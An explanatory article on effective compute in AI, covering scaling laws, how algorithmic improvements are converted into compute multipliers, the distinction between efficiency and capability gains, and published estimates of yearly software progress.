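# Effective compute and the distinction between efficiency gains and capability gains in AI

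## Background on compute, efficiency and capability

Effective compute is a measure of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that lets it match last year's best model with a third of the computation. Its effective compute is then three times its physical computing power. Forecasters use the measure to estimate how fast AI is improving and what might happen once AI systems do most of the research on their own successors. The measure uses a single scale for improvements that reduce the computation a model needs and improvements that let a model do something no earlier model could do. There is still no settled way to convert between the two.

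### What compute is and where it goes

"Compute" is shorthand for computing resources and has several meanings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that it can mean the chips themselves or the speed at which they calculate. In discussions of effective compute, it usually means the amount of calculation done, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers by a computer. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, and multiplying speed by running time gives the total FLOP.

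*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes estimates of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for training GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released some four years later. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assume a chip that has a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, runs at 15% to 35% of that speed during the main phase of training, and costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2.00, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one chip nearly 13,000 years, or 50,000 chips about three months, and would cost roughly $225 million.

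Training compute is the computation used to train a model. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. In the first phase, pre-training, a program feeds text to the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word or part of one) with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. This phase takes weeks or months. In the second phase, post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

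Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time somebody asks a question, and longer answers cost more. Using more inference compute can also improve a model's answers, up to a point, without changing its weights. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues attribute particularly large gains in mathematics, programming and science to this extra compute.

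Outsiders tend to forget experiment compute, which companies use to test ideas on smaller training runs before committing to a big one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, says these smaller runs are often called "derisking runs". Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and other development work. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending, final runs took about 23% and 12%. These figures cover only three companies and measure shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments' share of FLOP is probably lower than their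 share of spending.

The same chips can often do all three jobs, and "compute" may refer to any of them. Most people mean training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the word only for inference compute, because the paper is about AI systems working as researchers, and those systems run on inference compute.

### Scaling laws

AI researchers came to use training compute as a yardstick because performance depends on it in a surprisingly regular way. They usually measure performance during training by the loss, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the true next token.

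A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the amount of compute. In a simple version,

L = E + a / C^b

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since some text is just unpredictable. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published laws of this kind for language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022, with a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training text.

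The exponent b is small. If b is 0.05, which is close to what Kaplan's group found, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and halving that part takes about a million times more compute. Adding a fixed amount of compute therefore reduces the loss by less and less as models grow, while multiplying compute by a fixed factor keeps producing the same proportional improvement. This is why researchers describe progress in multiples ("ten times the compute") and draw their graphs on logarithmic scales, where each step along the axis is a multiplication.

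Scaling laws are useful because a laboratory can fit a curve to small training runs and predict how a large one should perform. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the Kaplan and Hoffmann papers as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales.

Users care about whether a model can fix their code, not about its loss. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. Benchmark scores also tend to rise with training compute, though less regularly. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so they flatten out near the top, and Epoch AI notes that a straight line relating compute to capability makes little sense for raw benchmark scores. A straight line is more reasonable for a composite index of many benchmarks, or for the logarithm of a model's time horizon. The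 time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need.

Particular abilities can also appear abruptly while average performance improves smoothly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. A scaling law predicts average loss over a large body of text, but it doesn't predict which tasks a model with a given loss will be able to do.

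### Efficiency, capability and throughput gains

In their supplementary material, Chan and colleagues divide AI progress into efficiency improvements and capability improvements. An efficiency improvement means that new systems use less compute or data to do the same tasks about as well as earlier systems. A capability improvement means that new systems can do tasks that earlier systems could not, or perform better than earlier systems could.

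For an everyday efficiency gain, take the models that OpenAI released in 2026 under the name GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), a member of the family called Terra matches the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. A customer who was happy with GPT-5.5 gets the same work for less money. (Price is an imperfect stand-in for compute, since a company can also cut its prices by accepting a lower profit.)

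Two Anthropic models illustrate a capability gain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer around five hours. That task length, called the model's time horizon, was estimated at around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR had few tasks long enough to test the newer model properly, so the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the size of the jump is quite uncertain. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models were still improving fast in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities were getting harder to measure. For users, some jobs that were too long to hand over to the old model became worth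 handing over to the new one.

The second half of Chan and colleagues' definition of capability covers better performance on tasks that earlier systems could already attempt, so the category is broader than it first sounds. Raising a model's score on a physics exam from 70% to 80% is a capability gain even if each question could already be answered by at least one earlier model.

Throughput gains are a third case. The operator gets more useful computation per second or per dollar from the same hardware, but the model's abilities stay the same, so a ChatGPT user would notice, at most, faster replies. OpenAI describes several such gains. One comes from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once instead of producing them one by one. Improvements to the small model made token generation more than 15% more efficient.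 OpenAI also rewrote its kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the arithmetic on the chips. This and related kernel work cut the cost of serving its models by 20%.

OpenAI calls all of this "efficiency", as most people would. A separate name is useful because a throughput gain need not save any FLOP. Better kernels can shorten the time chips spend waiting for data without changing how many operations an answer takes. Speculative decoding typically adds operations, because the small model has to run as well and the large model rejects some of its guesses. Other techniques do save FLOP. For example, a system that stores its work on a long document and reuses it for the next question avoids repeating that arithmetic. Whether a saving counts as "less compute" therefore depends on whether one counts operations, hours of chip time or dollars.

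New AI models usually bring both efficiency gains and capability gains. Bengio and colleagues use GPT-5 as their example of an efficient model, because OpenAI likely trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 also scores higher than GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, so it is also a capability gain by Chan and colleagues' definitions.

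### Why forecasters want a common unit

Forecasting how good AI will be in five years requires combining several trends. Companies are spending more on training, chips are getting cheaper for the work they do, and methods are improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the last two trends in terms of FLOP per dollar and performance per FLOP. Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives total FLOP, and multiplying that by performance per FLOP gives performance.

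Suppose that over some period a company doubles its spending, a dollar comes to buy 1.5 times as many FLOP, and better methods halve the FLOP needed for any given result. Physical compute triples, and the better methods contribute another factor of two, so the company can achieve what would have taken six times its original compute with the old methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines growth in training compute with growth in algorithmic efficiency in this way and calls the result "effective training compute". On a logarithmic scale these factors add, so a forecaster can stack hardware and software growth in a single chart.

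The unit also helps compare models from different years. A benchmark can't measure further progress once models score close to 100%, and the tests that challenge today's models would have been far too hard for those of 2019. A forecaster who can express the gap between two models as a multiple of compute can use one scale for the whole period.

Effective compute is also useful to regulators. A rule that applies to training runs above a certain number of FLOP weakens as methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with runs below the threshold. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the amount of monitored compute must either grow over time or start out large.

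### One number for two kinds of gain

Effective compute works as a unit because people can describe the same software improvement in two ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, treats algorithmic progress both as a fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability and as a rise in capability for a fixed amount of training compute. Epoch AI explains the connection with a graph of capability against training compute, on which a better method moves the whole curve to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves shows how much less compute the old result now needs, and the vertical distance shows how much more capability the old amount of compute now produces. A laboratory with a new method can take the benefit in either form, and the multiplier is the same.

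If a forecaster can describe every gain as "worth N times more compute", efficiency gains and capability gains may differ only in how they are described, although the definitions suggested a firmer distinction. Chan and colleagues write that a measure of software quality should in principle include both kinds of improvement, but that it is "currently unclear" how it should trade one off against the other.

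The distinction between efficiency gains and capability gains matters for forecasts of AI that improves AI. A model that takes less compute to run lets a laboratory run more automated researchers of the same ability, while a more able model might do research that no number of the older ones could do. If the two kinds of gain speed up research by different amounts, a forecast that counts them as the same increase in effective compute could be badly wrong about how fast AI will progress, or whether progress will accelerate at all.

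## How a better algorithm is converted into a compute multiplier

The practice of expressing better software as a multiple of compute grew out of an attempt to measure savings alone. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, set out to measure how fast machine learning methods were improving. The usual record of progress, a list of new top scores, was little help because it doesn't show how much compute the training used, the scores are in units that can't be added up, and equal gains are not equally hard: going from 94.99% to 99.99% on a test is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. The paper therefore held the score fixed and counted how many operations each new method needed to reach it.

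### The AlexNet measurement

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained each newer network from scratch, mostly using public code, until it reached that accuracy. They then calculated its training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images processed up to that point. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 1/44 as much training compute as AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same years, hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would have become about 11 times more efficient.

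Similar compute multipliers can reflect quite different improvements. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many FLOP, which multiplies to a factor of 44. ShuffleNet, a 2017 design, has a factor of 21 because it needed 3.8 times fewer passes and each took 5.5 times fewer FLOP.

The measured gain is also sensitive to training details. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how strongly training adjusts the newer networks' weights. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing the networks' final accuracy.

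An earlier analysis by Dario Amodei and Hernandez had estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. By 2018 the best network needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two figures to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They defined the term by imagining what it would have cost to "scale up" the methods of 2012 to the abilities of 2018, with more compute, bigger networks, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper, and it was, since it applied a factor from image recognition to Go, video games and language.

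Hernandez and Brown had measured how much compute new methods needed to reach an old level of performance. Effective compute, under this definition, instead depends on how much compute old methods would need to reach a new level. They expected this comparison to give much larger numbers. AlexNet's multiplier in their measurement is 1 because it is the baseline, although no earlier system had reached its accuracy. They also considered DQN, a game-playing system from 2013. Scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo, DeepMind's later Go program, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They therefore thought that 44 might strongly underestimate the progress in image recognition. Runs of that size are too expensive, so they suggested using scaling laws to estimate the compute needed.

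### The definition in use today

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, put the multiplier inside a scaling law. They start from a version in which the loss depends on the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Training compute is then roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. They treat better methods as if they enlarged N and D, which gives

effective compute ≈ 6 × (effective N) × (effective D).

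For example, if better methods double the value of each weight every 36 months and the value of each token every 18 months, effective compute doubles every 12 months even with no new chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a more general definition that doesn't depend on any particular scaling law. Suppose the old method needs compute M × C to perform as well as the new method does with compute C. The new method then has a compute multiplier of M relative to the old one, and

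effective compute = M × C.

Here C is physical training compute. Gundlach and colleagues write the multiplier as a function of compute because it may differ between small and large runs. A "method" can be anything that changes what a given amount of training compute produces, so Epoch AI counts better training data as well as better algorithms.

The definition also works for techniques that developers apply after the main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys such techniques, including better prompts, training a model to use a web browser, and choosing the best of several answers. The techniques help with different tasks, which makes them hard to compare directly. The paper therefore estimates how much additional training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique,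 and calls this the compute-equivalent gain, another name for the compute multiplier. The gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques and more than twentyfold for some, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

In these cases, the models got better at their tasks, but nobody saved any compute. The multiplier expresses the improvement as compute saved relative to a larger training run that never took place.

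### Why "cheaper" and "better" become the same number

A hypothetical capability index rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the old method scores 50 and a new method scores 55.

Suppose the old method scores 50 with 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while the new method scores 55 with the same compute. To score 55, the old method would need √10, or about 3.2, times as much compute, which is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new method's multiplier is therefore 3.2. If the new method also gains 10 points per tenfold increase, it can score 50 with 3.2 times less compute than the old method used. In that case, the five-point gain at equal compute is equivalent to a 3.2-fold saving in compute at equal score.

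Most of this does not depend on the invented numbers. If performance always rises with compute and the old method can reach the new score, it does so at exactly one amount of compute. Every upward shift of the curve is then also a leftward shift, as in Epoch AI's graph.

Effective compute measures a model's performance by the amount of compute the baseline method would have needed to match it. Unlike the multiplier, it depends on how a laboratory uses the efficiency gain. If a laboratory adopts the new method and still trains with 10²⁴ FLOP, its effective compute rises to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it instead uses 3.2 times less compute to train an equally good model, its effective compute stays at 10²⁴ FLOP. A forecaster who multiplies growth in physical compute by growth in efficiency therefore assumes that laboratories use the entire gain to train better models.

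### The exchange rate depends on the slope

The invented index gained 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If it had gained 20, the same five-point improvement would have been equivalent to only a 1.8-fold increase in compute. A given improvement converts to a smaller multiplier when the baseline curve is steeper, because less additional compute would produce the same gain.

The scaling law makes this exact. In the formula L = E + a / C^b, the removable part of the loss is a / C^b. Suppose a new method cuts the removable part by a fraction s at every level of compute. The old method matches it with compute M × C when

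a / (M × C)^b = (1 − s) × a / C^b.

Cancelling a and C leaves M^b = 1 / (1 − s), so

M = (1 / (1 − s))^(1/b).

Gundlach and colleagues report two values of the exponent b for language models, 0.093 from their own experiments and 0.154 from the 2022 work by Hoffmann's group at DeepMind. A 10% cut in the removable loss is equivalent to using about 3.1 times as much compute if b is 0.093, and about 2.0 times as much if b is 0.154.

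| Cut in removable loss | Multiplier if b = 0.093 | Multiplier if b = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 11 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1,700 | 90 |

For small improvements the exponent hardly matters. For a method that halves the removable loss, the two multipliers differ by a factor of 19.

Both exponents could be right, since the two groups used different training data and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. But a large multiplier can mean either that a new method is very good or just that extra compute does little for the old one, and the multiplier alone doesn't show which.

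The estimate of E, the loss that no amount of compute removes, matters too. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 and cite published estimates from 1.68 to 2.01, partly because some text is more predictable than other text. Suppose a new method lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.44. If E is 1.9, the removable loss falls from 0.60 to 0.54, a cut of 10%, and with an exponent of 0.093 the multiplier is 3.1. If E is 1.7, the same drop is a cut of 7.5% and the multiplier is 2.3. (A researcher who changed E would also refit the exponent, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the exponent moves relatively little.)

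### What the conversion needs

The old and new methods need a common measure of performance. Pre-training loss is a common choice, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. An advance in reinforcement learning alone would therefore have a multiplier of exactly 1 on pre-training loss, however much it improved a model's code. The multiplier could be large on a programming benchmark. A fair comparison of losses also has to use the same text for both methods, since loss is lower on more predictable text.

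Analysts who use a single target also have to choose its difficulty. Hernandez and Brown repeated their measurement at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network than AlexNet, and found almost the same pace, with the compute needed halving every 17 months. But they had checked only one other target. Epoch AI later fitted a statistical model to a hundred image-recognition models and found that the pace measured with Hernandez and Brown's approach could vary about tenfold depending on the target accuracy. Early networks can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so better algorithms look unimportant. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

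The old method's performance must also keep rising with compute until it matches the new method's. Gundlach and colleagues note that if it levels off below that point, the multiplier is undefined, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

A single multiplier also requires the two curves to be parallel when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Otherwise the gap between them depends on where one measures it.

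A compute multiplier is always relative to a baseline. EfficientNet-b0 has a multiplier of 44 relative to AlexNet but only 1.8 relative to the second version of ShuffleNet, which itself has a multiplier of 25 relative to AlexNet. Multiplying 25 by 1.8 gives 45, which matches 44 apart from rounding, because Hernandez and Brown measured all three multipliers at the same accuracy. Multiplying gains from papers that used different tests and baselines has no such justification.

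### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. If 97% counts as matching BERT, distillation has a compute multiplier of about 33.

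A student model distilled from BERT learns to imitate it, so more training mostly brings the student closer to BERT. Its curve starts far to the left of the original method's and flattens out near BERT's level. There is therefore no reason to expect that spending BERT's entire training budget on distillation would produce a model as good as the original method would with 33 times the compute, even though a simple shift of the curve would imply it. Distillation of this kind greatly reduces the compute needed for known abilities without raising the best that anyone can build, so a laboratory that multiplied its whole budget by 33 would overestimate the models it can train.

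Even as a measure of compute savings, 33 is too high, because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Training one student and its teacher takes 103% of BERT's compute, and the average per student drops to about 4% only if a developer trains a hundred students from the same teacher. The student also retains only 97% of BERT's capabilities. Nearly a third of AlexNet's training went to its last 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, so recovering the missing 3% of BERT's capabilities might also take a lot of compute.

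### Gains that save time but not operations

FlashAttention is a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. It produces the same result as the standard calculation but moves less data between the chip's fast and slow memory. Gundlach and colleagues list it among the advances that cut time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, so by their measure its multiplier is 1 despite these savings.

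Suppose FlashAttention shortens a training run by a fifth. The same chips can then do 25% more training each month, so FlashAttention's multiplier is 1.25 measured in chip-hours. For a laboratory that pays for chips by the hour, the multiplier is also 1.25 in dollars if the hourly price stays the same.

Whether a forecast includes this gain depends on how the forecaster counts compute. If the forecaster counts the FLOP that chips actually perform, the gain already appears as extra physical compute, so the multiplier should stay at 1. If the forecaster multiplies the number of chips by hours and an assumed constant speed, the forecast misses the gain unless the multiplier includes it. Combining a multiplier measured in dollars with a count of FLOP performed counts the gain twice.

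Measured gains can differ greatly depending on whether the unit is FLOP or dollars. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50 fell tenfold in about four years. In DAWNBench, a public competition to train networks to this accuracy cheaply, entrants cut the cost by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60, within a year of the competition's announcement. The dollar figure combines better algorithms with better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 leaves out better kernels, fuller use of chips and low-precision arithmetic, which lets chips do more operations per second by using shorter numbers. Leaving these out is sensible in a study of algorithms, but someone predicting what a company can train next year on a given budget would want to include them.

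### Who uses the unit

Most people who use the concept of effective compute are forecasters. Ho and colleagues trace it through Hernandez and Brown's paper, a 2022 study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and a 2023 economic model by Tom Davidson.

Anthropic's safety rules also use effective compute. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. An increase of fourfold or more on automated tests in risky domains required a comprehensive assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of data from areas such as programming and science.

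Anthropic measured improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, by elapsed time. Six months' worth of them triggered the same assessment, because the company did not yet have a metric to estimate their effect more precisely. Davidson and colleagues had already published rough multipliers for such improvements, but Anthropic evidently did not think it could base a safety rule on those numbers.

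The fourfold trigger is no longer in force. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, mentions the trigger only in its record of past changes. A footnote still uses the same accounting to explain what doubling the speed of AI progress would mean. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. At double speed it would be about 81-fold, or two normal years of progress in one. If physical compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth, so software progress would have to triple in speed for overall progress to double.

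That footnote helps define Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on the evidence, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Legal limits generally use physical compute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, while the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not.

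In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing the company's loss curve and discussing the drawbacks of such limits. A limit on loss needs neither a baseline method nor an exchange rate, because a laboratory can measure loss directly. Companies would still have to agree on which text to use for the measurement, and they would need something else to cover the gains from reinforcement learning.

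## How the multipliers are estimated from real models

Hernandez and Brown could retrain old image networks because those networks were small. Training a language model with 2019 methods on a modern budget would be very expensive, and the model would have little practical use. Researchers therefore mostly estimate the rate of software progress from models that already exist. For each model, they need an estimate of its training compute, a measure of its ability and a release date. Companies often keep the compute secret and benchmarks go out of date quickly, so the datasets are small. Anson Ho surveyed the results for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found error bars that ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

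### Adding dates to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models that they or others had tested on three old collections of text. For 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, they could find the loss, the publication date, the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. They then fitted a scaling law in which each weight and each token becomes more valuable as time passes:

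L = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. The constants g and h are the rates at which better methods raise the value of weights and tokens, respectively. Effective compute is proportional to effective N times effective D, so software alone makes it grow at the rate g + h and double every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

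The fit estimates how much size lowers the loss by comparing models of different sizes from the same year. It then compares models of the same size from different years to estimate how much a year of better methods lowers the loss. Together, these estimates give the increase in size that would lower the loss as much as a year of better methods. Later models are usually bigger too, so comparisons in which only size or only year changes are rare, and Ho and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of their data.

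Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. To choose between them, they left out one AI model at a time and checked how well a formula fitted to the rest predicted it. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a compute multiplier of about 2.7 a year. The published conference version keeps the estimate of about eight months but widens the interval to roughly 2 to 22 months, even though the confidence level is lower, at 90%. That interval corresponds to a multiplier of between 1.5 and 64 a year.

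Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total multiplier of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues are wary of the 22,000 figure because their data doesn't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. That comparison would require an enormous model trained in 2014, and nobody trained one.

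The estimate also covers only pre-training, which has become a serious omission. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Measuring software progress by loss alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

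### Using benchmark scores instead of loss

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with a single capability score, C, for each model, estimated from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It also gives each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected score rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Old and new models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. The original GPT-4 has a C of 1.60, and GPT-5 has a C of 2.65.

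The paper then relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures the value of extra compute, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. The paper estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them should isolate the effect of compute. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points.

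Once k is known, b is the part of a model's score that compute doesn't explain. Among models that set capability records, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 points a year. The yearly compute multiplier is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

But k comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone has a k of 0.20 and implies a multiplier of 4, with a 95% interval of 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 alone has a k of 0.12 and implies a multiplier of 20, with an interval of 7 to 50. A flatter slope gives a larger multiplier, which is the exchange-rate problem again. The researchers found the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude it.

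They also repeated the calculation using the models with the highest b at each date, regardless of capability. This raises the multiplier from 6 to 9 a year. A model can hold the capability record because its developer spent heavily on it, even if a smaller model from another company uses better methods.

### Comparing models at one level of ability

A simpler method needs no formula for how ability depends on compute. The analyst picks a level of ability and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, shows how fast the compute required is falling.

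*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a version of this calculation. According to Ho's survey for Epoch AI, the paper's central result is 10-fold a year, and its estimates at different levels range from 2-fold to 400-fold. The survey also lists a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, who found a median of 16-fold a year. After considering other evidence, he guessed 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

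Each line is fitted to only a handful of models, so its slope can be implausibly steep. At one level in Scher's analysis, it was about 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5, for example, came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Software did not improve that much. OpenAI used compute more efficiently than xAI, and the two models happened to be released close together. Taking the median over many levels reduces the effect of such outliers, but it doesn't correct for the possibility that the first model to reach a level used compute inefficiently.

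Ho also compares OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute in 2020. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho converted the score gap into an equivalent difference in compute, using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's other non-reasoning models, and got a software gain of about 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

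### Evidence from prices and time horizons

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the cost of running models has changed. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the price per token, so a model with cheap tokens and long-winded answers gets no unfair advantage. They then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (date),

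with the score transformed so that it has no upper limit. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price falls for an unchanged score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, for the models that offered the best scores for their price, it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for some of that fall. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition should keep prices near cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3-fold a year. Tadepalli quotes the estimate for GPQA Diamond as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

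This estimate concerns inference compute, which a developer can reduce by using more training compute. One way is to train a small model on far more text than would make sense if only training compute mattered. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Some of the 3.22 could therefore come from shifting compute from inference to training.

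Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. Newer models often do better partly because they write more before answering. An analyst who compares reasoning models with older models by training compute alone will attribute the gains from that extra inference to better software.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same kind of accounting to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, M × C, where M is the software multiplier. If it rises as a power γ of effective compute, then

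growth of horizon = γ × (growth of M + growth of C),

where growth means the proportional rate, such as 10% a month. METR's data give the growth of the horizon, and estimates of training compute give the growth of C. Only γ is missing, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which the training method stays the same while compute varies.

Suppose that γ is one half, and that time horizons and physical compute both grow 3.3-fold a year. Effective compute must then have grown by 3.3 squared, or about 11-fold. Physical compute accounts for a factor of 3.3, which leaves another factor of 3.3 for software. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the software factor is about 3.5 a year.

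Software might not have improved at this rate without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute drives better methods, so that halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon. Their model, using OpenAI's spending projections, predicts a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

| Source | What stays fixed | Software gain per year | Interval or range |
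|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on older text | about 3× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models with record scores | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same paper, models with the best methods | Combined benchmark score | 9× | 3–40× |
| The same paper, direct comparison | Narrow band of combined scores | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, as listed by Epoch AI | Level of ability | 16× (median); 20× (overall guess) | 2–200× (80%, for the guess) |
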